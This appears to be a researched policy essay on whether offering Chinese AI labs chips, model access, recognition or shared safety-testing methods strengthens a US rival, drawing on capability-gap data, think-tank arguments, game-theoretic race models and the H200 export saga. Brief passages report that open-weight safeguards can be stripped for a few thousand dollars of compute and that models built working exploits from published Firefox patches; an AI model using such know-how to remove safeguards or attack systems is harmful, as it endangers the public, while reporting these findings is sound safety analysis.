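# Whether Western inducements to Chinese AI labs strengthen strategic rivals

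## What could be offered to Chinese AI labs, and why it is disputed

Some people concerned with AI safety want American and allied companies or governments to offer Chinese AI developers benefits such as chips, customers or a place at an international summit in return for safer conduct. Critics object that any benefit worth having would help a geopolitical competitor of the United States. Proponents reply that safety promises matter most from the developers with the most capable models, and that several of those developers are Chinese.

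Such an offer is an inducement. In return, the giver usually hopes to get a safety commitment, which is a developer's public promise to test its models for severe risks, such as whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, and to act on the results.

### The labs and their distance from the frontier

A Chinese AI lab is a company or institute headquartered in China that trains its own advanced models. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai and makes the GLM models) are three of the best known, and all are young companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are much larger technology companies that also have AI labs. Xiaomi, better known for phones, recently rose to near the top. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was one of the models Kimi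 K3.1 Pro overtook in October 2026.

Many of these labs' leading models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet. This matters for safety because a developer cannot supervise a model running on someone else's computer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, and the model refused none of them.

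The frontier is the level of ability of the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The most recent general estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a composite index of test results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight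 model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

In cybersecurity the gap is roughly twice as long. Epoch AI's researchers estimated it at six to seven months in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Zhipu's GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model at such work, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

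Part of the difference is timing, since Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the newer model may not have closed the gap, because Moonshot measured its ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Models' abilities are also uneven. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's general measure, yet it scored 32.2 percent in a joint American and British test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

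The choice of test matters at least as much. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. The model scored 90 percent on a well-known set of public science questions, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI built and never published, it scored 44 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

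*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It attributes the difference to developers either letting test questions leak into their training data or tuning their models to do well on familiar tests. But people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host that serves a model badly makes it look weaker than it is.

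The apparent size of the gap also depends on the unit used to measure it. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by just 2.7 percent in March. CAISI's eight-month estimate dates from April. A lead of a few percentage points can take months to make up, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

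It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it has widened since January 2025. But in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. All of these comparisons leave out models that labs have built but not released. As of late 2026, the lag is probably about three months in general ability, and perhaps double that or more in hacking and on questions that the labs have not seen before.

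Critics in Congress doubt that even the longer figure is very reassuring. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected the assumption that Chinese models "remain safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Its evidence was an American developer's finding, in September, that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to Epoch AI's figure of six to seven, so the disagreement seems to be about whether a lag of that length is safe.

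Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, and this small gap supports both sides of the dispute over inducements. A careless release by a Chinese lab can do serious harm outside China, which is a reason to offer inducements, but even modest help might move the lab past an American competitor. If the gap were three years, the models' safety would hardly matter outside China, and a little help would not change the ranking.

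### The offers

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the resource in which the United States and China differ most. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chips are therefore the obvious thing to offer. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) outlined the bargain after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. It argued that if Beijing made a credible commitment to reducing AI risks, many of Washington's stated reasons for export controls would no longer apply, and Chinese companies might be able to import advanced chips again. The article also pointed out a weakness in the idea. President Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the talks, and a safety commitment would not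 have addressed the motives behind them.

Recognition, at the other extreme, involves no hardware. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to join (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

| Inducement | Real or proposed example | Who could grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Renewed chip sales in return for a credible safety commitment, the bargain in The Diplomat | The US government, by licensing exports; chip makers then choose whether to sell |
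| Access to American models and cloud services | A hypothetical case: a paid, supervised account for a lab that accepts outside testing | AI developers and cloud companies, within limits that the government sets |
| Access to Western customers | American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models, which the House Homeland Security Committee investigated | Any company that buys or builds on a model, unless a government forbids it |
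| Scientific exchange | Joint work on safety tests, on the pattern of American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety | Universities, companies and government institutes |
| Recognition | Zhipu's place among the Seoul signatories, recorded by the Carnegie Endowment | Governments that host summits or hold talks; companies and industry bodies |

The House committees found that American businesses adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. This commercial use is not yet fully an inducement, because customers who wanted safer conduct would have to make their purchases conditional on it. That is hard when the model is a free download, but the committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, which would give them a chance to ask for safer conduct.

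### What "strengthening a rival" can mean

Critics argue that inducements strengthen a strategic rival. Participants in the debate use that phrase for three different effects, and an offer can have one without the others.

One effect is a rise in China's absolute AI capability, meaning that its models can do more than before, regardless of what American models can do. This is the effect to worry about when the harm does not depend on which country is ahead. For example, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build functioning attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

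Critics can also mean that an offer narrows the American lead, measured in months. If American and Chinese labs share a testing method that saves each of them a month of work, Chinese models improve but the lead stays the same. The lead can also shrink without China receiving anything, as when an American lab delays its next model for safety reasons.

Finally, an offer can add to China's military or diplomatic power, though better models do not do so automatically. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide military deployment. This account comes from *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation published by the Chinese news site Huxiu. The same report treats low prices as a source of influence,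 because Chinese models can cost as little as one seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, and foreign users who build on them come to depend on them. The House committees fear that American businesses will become dependent in the same way.

An offer might benefit China even if no chips or code change hands. A seat at a summit, for example, might bring prestige, which is a form of diplomatic power. Saying that such an offer "gives China nothing" therefore answers only the worry about capability and perhaps the one about the lead.

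### Three questions for every inducement

An offer to a Chinese AI lab can be judged by what the lab gains that it would not otherwise have, what it does more safely as a result, and what legal and political problems the offer creates for the giver.

A lab's counterfactual gain from an inducement is what it would not have gained otherwise, and this can be much smaller than the market value of what is offered. The House committees, for example, cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. For a lab that already does this, an official account would add only what the unofficial route lacks, perhaps reliability or volume. Estimating the gain therefore requires knowing what the lab could buy, copy or build on its own, and how soon.

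The same test applies to conduct. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, and anyone crediting an inducement with a step like that would have to show that the company would not have taken it anyway. Signing a commitment is also poor evidence of safer conduct. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but its GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. Even real safeguards may not last on open-weight models, because users can remove them with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute, according to the House committees. Safer conduct might therefore require withholding the weights of some models, which is much more to ask of a company than a promise to run tests.

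The legal and political risks of making an offer depend partly on which lab receives it. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so exporting controlled goods and technology to it requires a licence, which officials usually refuse. An offer that would be lawful for another Chinese lab may therefore be unlawful for Zhipu. The political risk is harder to predict, but there is some evidence of its size. The House committees spent seven months investigating ordinary commercial adoption of Chinese models, and sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A company that set out to reward a Chinese lab, even for good behaviour, would probably face harder questions.

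## When making a rival's AI safer also makes the rival stronger

To test whether a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, its developer has to get the best performance it can out of the model on that task. Building a good safety test can therefore teach a lab something about making models more capable. A capability spillover is a gain in ability that comes from help meant to improve safety. Both sides of the dispute over inducements accept that spillovers happen, but they disagree about how large the spillovers are and whether Chinese labs would use the help to become safer at all.

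### The critics' case

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, set out the critics' argument in *Cooperate or Compete?* (Force Distance Times, 2024). They predict that Beijing will offer nominal cooperation on AI safety in exchange for looser restrictions on American technology and data. They also expect it to sign agreements that make American AI less competitive, break them, and then ask for further concessions in return for complying. They cite China's record in other fields, including nuclear power and climate, where they argue it took technology or broke promises.

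The argument only requires Chinese officials to care more about catching up than about AI risk. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks they do. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he accepted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he thinks that fear of falling further behind the United States drives Beijing's priorities, and that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. At the only such talks under Biden, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire adds that nobody could verify an agreement to limit AI, and that China would probably not keep one.

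McGuire favours narrow talks on safety combined with much tighter export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that Beijing, if it were that far behind, would fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep to them because it would expect superior American models to catch any cheating. On this view, helping China catch up is bad for American power and also bad for safety, because it removes China's reason to negotiate.

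One meeting in 2024 is weak evidence of how China would behave now, but the concern about bargaining remains. The two governments held their first AI dialogue of the Trump administration in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials who discuss tariffs and AI safety in the same talks can easily trade one for the other, although this doesn't show that anyone tried.

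### The proponents' case

Proponents point out that a dangerous model from any country can do harm anywhere. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, expected Chinese models to soon match the best American ones at hacking. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls can delay very powerful AI in China but not prevent it. If they are right, the United States has an interest in making sure that Chinese developers know how to control what they build.

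Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the most careful version of the argument in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country works on safety because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Contact between them is meant to help both get better at building AI safely and to let each see what precautions the other is taking. In practice, the two sides would share warnings about new threats and some methods of testing for dangerous abilities.

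Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be hard to separate from learning how to build it, but proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Where technical exchanges look too risky, the talks can stick to general approaches. Singer would set firmer limits, with neither side explaining how it gets models to reveal sensitive data or sharing specialised knowledge in fields such as biology.

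None of this requires trust. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has worked on the problem. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that Washington also gains insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities from safety talks.

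Sheehan rejects trading looser US chip controls for more Chinese work on AI safety. Making AI safe is a hard and changing problem, and Sheehan doesn't think a government would solve it as a reluctant concession to someone else. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want chips. Singer also rejects "chips for safety", as do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep access to American models out of the talks.

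So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. McGuire supports a dialogue confined to safety, and these proponents oppose offering hardware in exchange for safety. But Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split among experts, some of whom think a safety dialogue would require looser chip controls.

Official policy has moved roughly in Sheehan's direction. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include sharing test methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sheehan concedes that a programme this modest may not be enough.

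### Does safety matter most where the race is close?

Proponents claim that safety norms matter most where countries are contesting the frontier, partly because a careless release does more harm there. A model near the frontier can do things that defenders have not yet prepared for. That seems right, but the harm depends on what a model can do and who can get hold of it, and a lab's rank is only a rough guide to either. A lab five months behind that publishes its weights could easily do more damage than a frontier lab that keeps its weights private.

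In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China have more incentive to cooperate the closer they are in the AI race, because each faces a real chance of losing. They compare it to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, might reasonably run. If both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

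Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race might have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before, perhaps because better AI speeds up further AI research. Countries would then have good reason to race hard once they were ahead. They reply that an extra step is worth least when two competitors are level, and that either can cancel out the other's investment by matching it. They propose a joint American-Chinese frontier lab, which would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. This would be a far larger inducement than anything Sheehan has in mind.

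A close race may also make cooperation harder. McGuire expects Beijing to refuse any serious limit as long as it believes it can catch up, and neither government can be sure that the other has stopped racing. Safety norms are probably worth most at labs whose models are already dangerous, but those labs won't necessarily be the most willing to adopt them.

### Relative gains

Much of the disagreement is about whether a country should care about its own gains or about its gains relative to its rival's. If an American model scores 100 on a test and a Chinese model scores 90, a shared technique that raises both scores by 2 percent widens the American lead from 10 points to 10.2. If only the Chinese lab learns the technique, the lead falls to 8.2.

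A government that cared only about absolute gains would not object to the one-sided transfer, but one that cared about relative gains would count it as a loss, because it expects to compete with China for markets and perhaps to fight it. Brundage and Werner think that American and Chinese interests coincide at the extremes, since neither country wants to lose control of AI and both could become much richer from it. Between those extremes, their interests conflict over how much power each country gets.

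Even if the United States is concerned about relative gains, it may still have reason to help China make its AI safer, because a disaster that hurts both countries is bad for the United States even if it hurts China more. Several researchers have built formal models of how to weigh a smaller chance of shared disaster against a smaller U.S. lead.

### A pact to share technology

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines when a technology leader and a laggard could make a deal in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear power.

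In the model, two states choose in each period whether to fund research. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of completing "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A discovery that only the leader has is worth α to the leader in each period. Once both states have it, each gets α/2 per period. By sharing, the leader therefore permanently loses half of the discovery's value, which is how the model accounts for relative gains.

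Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which completes transformative AI. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard resumes research, both return to permanent racing. The leader benefits because it is certain to finish first, and the laggard benefits because it gets new technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and it shares only what it has already tried.

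Whether the pact holds depends on the gap:

- If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large enough gap always prevents a race. The laggard either takes the deal or gives up without one.
- If ordinary discoveries are worth a moderate amount and the stakes of winning are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. This also requires that discoveries come quickly and that each has only a small chance of completing transformative AI.
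- If ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal, the two states race whatever the gap.

Stafford and Trager give an example of the middle case. Each period of research lowers a player's payoff by 1. An ordinary discovery adds 0.9 per period, winning adds 1 per period and losing subtracts 4 per period. With these numbers, the pact holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it breaks the pact because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact. Each discovery the leader gives away lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, which at the example's discount rate adds up to more than eight times the loss from a period of research. The leader would lose more this way than it would gain by holding off a rival who would probably lose anyway.

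The pact works only when the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the deal however large the leader's advantage, but the leader no longer worries enough about losing to share anything.

This complicates McGuire's strategy. The model supports the idea that a laggard becomes more willing to make a deal as it falls further behind, but in the example the leader becomes less willing. McGuire explains why China would keep an agreement if it were two years behind, but says much less about why the United States would still accept limits on its own AI with that lead.

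The leader could also offer money, but in some cases only sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to be worth paying. The laggard expects this and would start racing before the payments stop. The leader expects that too, so the deal never begins. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard always remains close enough to start racing again. Critics object that this keeps a rival in contention, but in this model the leader keeps its side of the deal because the rival could race again.

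The pact can also survive some cheating. Stafford and Trager find cases in which it holds even though the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The pact works best when transformative AI is far off, or when accidents are likely or harmful, because secret research then isn't worth doing.

However, the pact requires much more of the laggard than any safety commitment requires of a Chinese lab. China would have to stop pursuing the most advanced AI and accept second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will never agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a deal in which both countries slow down. The model also measures the gap by the number of discoveries, and nobody knows whether a lag of three to eight months corresponds to one,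 two or ten of them.

### Frustrated laggards and safer weapons

Chinese labs will not stop research in return for American testing methods, so it matters what a rival does when it stays in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), another preliminary draft, studies two states competing to deploy a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up over time. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would ruin both states. Only a state at the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

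A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers it by an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity because it measures how much a state minds its rival's victory. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but a hostile state may risk one to avoid losing.

A tied race is often less dangerous than an uneven one. In one of the authors' examples, a state runs an 11 percent risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a 1 percent risk if it deploys one level below its limit. A laggard at the lowest level has only one version to deploy, so it must take the 11 percent risk. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1 percent risk. If the laggard is hostile and its crude technology has a good chance of working, the shared risk falls when it catches up.

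More exactly, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's crude version ends the race, by winning or causing a disaster. If the product is above a certain threshold, the laggard gambles and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. Below the threshold, the laggard waits until it has caught up and a tie is more dangerous. If the product is no more than twice the smaller risk, which is 0.02 in this example, neither state deploys until the technology is safe.

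This result seems to support helping China catch up, but the authors point out that shared risk can also fall if the leader moves so far ahead that the laggard gives up, which is close to what McGuire wants. They warn against drawing general advice from the result and suggest that reducing hostility may work better than changing the gap.

Their other main finding is that making a technology safer may lead states to use it when they would otherwise have held back, which is a warning to anyone who shares safety research. In an example with low enmity (0.3), neither the leader nor the laggard deploys while the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent. If they draw level above that threshold, they deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. In this example, cutting the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent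 raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent.

A lab that was holding back a model for lack of safeguards could react the same way if someone gave it a partial fix. The paper suggests it's sometimes better to wait to share safety research until it would greatly reduce the risk. It also finds that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would deploy the dangerous version anyway. In this respect, hostility between the United States and China is a reason to share safety methods, though critics treat it as a reason to share nothing.

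### What rivals learn about each other

Safety talks can also reveal how advanced each side's AI is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether revealing this makes a race more or less dangerous. In its model, two states each start with some research capability and decide how much of it to give up for safety. The rest is their performance in the race. The winner deploys the technology, and the less it has given up for safety, the more likely a disaster is.

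The result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. If luck matters more than performance, cutting corners gains little, so both states are careful. If the better performer always wins, even a small advantage is worth a large risk.

When capabilities are public, states that are far apart in capability compete less, because both can see who is likely to win, while closely matched states take more risks with safety. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 can be perfectly safe. If it is ahead by 0.45, its safety level is 0.5, so its victory ends in disaster half the time. If it is ahead by only 0.09, that rises to nine times out of ten.

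When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that cut corners because they suspect they are behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is safer when the states also know each other's capabilities, except in highly decisive races. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own, but no AI lab is that uninformed about its own capability.

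For the United States and China, this means openness could backfire if their labs are close and a small lead is decisive. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, which would suggest the race was not yet decisive. That is harder to assume now. But this risk probably isn't a strong objection to safety talks, because anyone can already see from public tests roughly how far apart the two countries' models are. Talks mainly add information about precautions, which this model doesn't cover. Sheehan argues that without such information, each side's leaders will assume the other side is ignoring safety altogether.

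Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. AI races are similar, because a lab in second place can still release a dangerous model.

### A rule for when help pays

The terms of the dispute are easier to see in a simple formula. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Help with safety is worth giving when

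a × r × H > k × c × V

The left side is the giver's expected benefit and the right side is the expected loss. The two cases in the table differ only in how likely the Chinese lab is to adopt the safety measure.

| Term | Meaning | Adoption fairly likely | Adoption unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that the lab adopts the measure | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| r | Cut in the probability of a cross-border disaster if it does | 0.02 | 0.02 |
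| H | Harm to the giver from such a disaster | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| k | Share of the spillover that the lab would not have got otherwise | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | Capability spillover | 2 | 2 |
| V | Cost to the giver per unit of spillover | 10 | 10 |
| a × r × H | Expected benefit | 6 | 2 |
| k × c × V | Expected cost | 4 | 4 |

The help is worth giving in only one of the two cases, and the break-even point is a 20 percent chance of adoption. Critics and proponents differ most over *a*, the chance of adoption. De la Bruyère and Picarsic think China will only pretend to cooperate, so for them *a* is close to zero and almost no help is worth giving. Sheehan thinks *a* can be much higher because Chinese developers have their own reasons to want safe models.

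They also disagree about how much a spillover would matter. McGuire thinks every month of the American lead is important for both security and trade, which makes *V* large. Brundage and Werner expect China to build advanced AI eventually, whatever the United States does, which suggests a low *k*, since help would then mostly speed up what would happen anyway. They disagree less about *H*, since McGuire accepts that a biological attack using AI could be catastrophic for both countries. Both sides can reduce *c* by choosing carefully what to share, as Singer's limits are meant to do.

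The formula also exposes a gap in Sheehan's test, which doesn't account for how likely a lab is to cause a disaster without the technique. If a lab has an 8 percent chance of causing a cross-border disaster, a technique that makes its model 25 percent safer cuts that chance by 2 percentage points, as in the table. If the chance is only 1 percent, the cut is a quarter of a point, and even with a 30 percent chance of adoption, the benefit is 0.75 against a cost of 4. A technique can therefore have an excellent ratio of safety to capability and still not be worth sharing with a lab that was unlikely to cause a disaster.

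The term *a* also poses a problem for proponents. Strictly, it should be the increase in the chance of adoption, which may be small if Chinese labs already want safe models for their own reasons. Help would do most for a lab that wants to be safer but doesn't know how.

The formula leaves out several factors that matter in the models. It assumes that a safety measure reduces risk, but Stafford and colleagues show that a partial improvement can increase it. It treats a smaller American lead only as a loss, but a change in the gap can also make either side more or less reckless. It also omits what the giver learns in return, which might be considerable if, as Sheehan expects, some future advances in safety come from China.

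It also treats each offer as a single transaction. De la Bruyère and Picarsic worry that China would break an agreement and then demand more in return for keeping the next one. Stafford and Trager's pact gives the leader some protection against this, because the leader hands over one discovery at a time and stops if the laggard breaks the deal. A giver can do the same with chips or with access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't take back a testing method once the other lab has learned it.

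## Chips and computing power as an inducement

Compute raises a lab's capability more directly than anything else an outsider could offer. A lab has to learn a testing method before benefiting from it, and a seat at a summit may never improve a model. Chips add computing power as soon as engineers install them, and the owner can use them for any purpose.

Training is the most familiar purpose. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks to set a model's parameters. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the recent dispute, has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, so one H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in a directory of data centres, imply that an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations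 per second. If a lab runs 10,000 H200s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and gets 30 percent of their peak speed, the run comes to

10,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

With twice as many chips, the lab could put twice as much compute into the model or finish in half the time.

Labs also need chips for research. Before a large training run, researchers test ideas on small models, and many of the ideas fail. A lab could split the same 10,000 chips into a hundred experiments of a hundred chips each, and with more chips it would find the good ideas sooner. The lab would keep what it learned even after the hardware was gone.

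Chips also run finished models for users, and every answer takes up chip time. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million users a month. Paying users bring in money to buy more chips, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at only about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

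A company can move chips from one use to another, so a seller can't easily confine them to harmless work. Even if a rule limited H200s to training models, they would free the buyer's other chips to serve customers.

China also has room for more chips. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. That gives China about 43 percent as much capacity, but it has only about a seventh as much AI compute. Although much of that capacity may not suit AI, the difference suggests that China is short of chips more than buildings or electricity.

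### The H200 sales

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 chip, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

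In January 2026 American officials began reviewing applications to export H200s case by case. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the deal routed them through the United States so that the US government could collect a 25 percent tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

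Beijing then imposed its own limits. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy some H200s for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) adds that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

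On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that only a "trivial" quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had been shipped to China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. American licences let each company buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong didn't have the power to run them, which made this a serious restriction.

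Sales picked up in the quarter that ended on October 25, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. This was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports.

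On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before amid personal allegations, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. On November 16, the US government had issued new rules covering remote access to chips, among other things. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that national security was making "major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Any of these, or Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in, could explain the halt.

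### Did the buyers promise anything about safety?

There is no sign that the export terms required buyers to take AI safety measures. AsiaOne describes a list of approved customers, a tariff, and case-by-case review "subject to security conditions". Neither it nor the accounts by Technopolis News and Quaggin mention any requirement for a buyer to test its models for severe risks, publish the results or sign a safety commitment. Security conditions on exports usually concern who gets the goods and whether an army could use them. They could in principle cover an AI developer's conduct, but at least one of the accounts would probably have mentioned such an unusual requirement.

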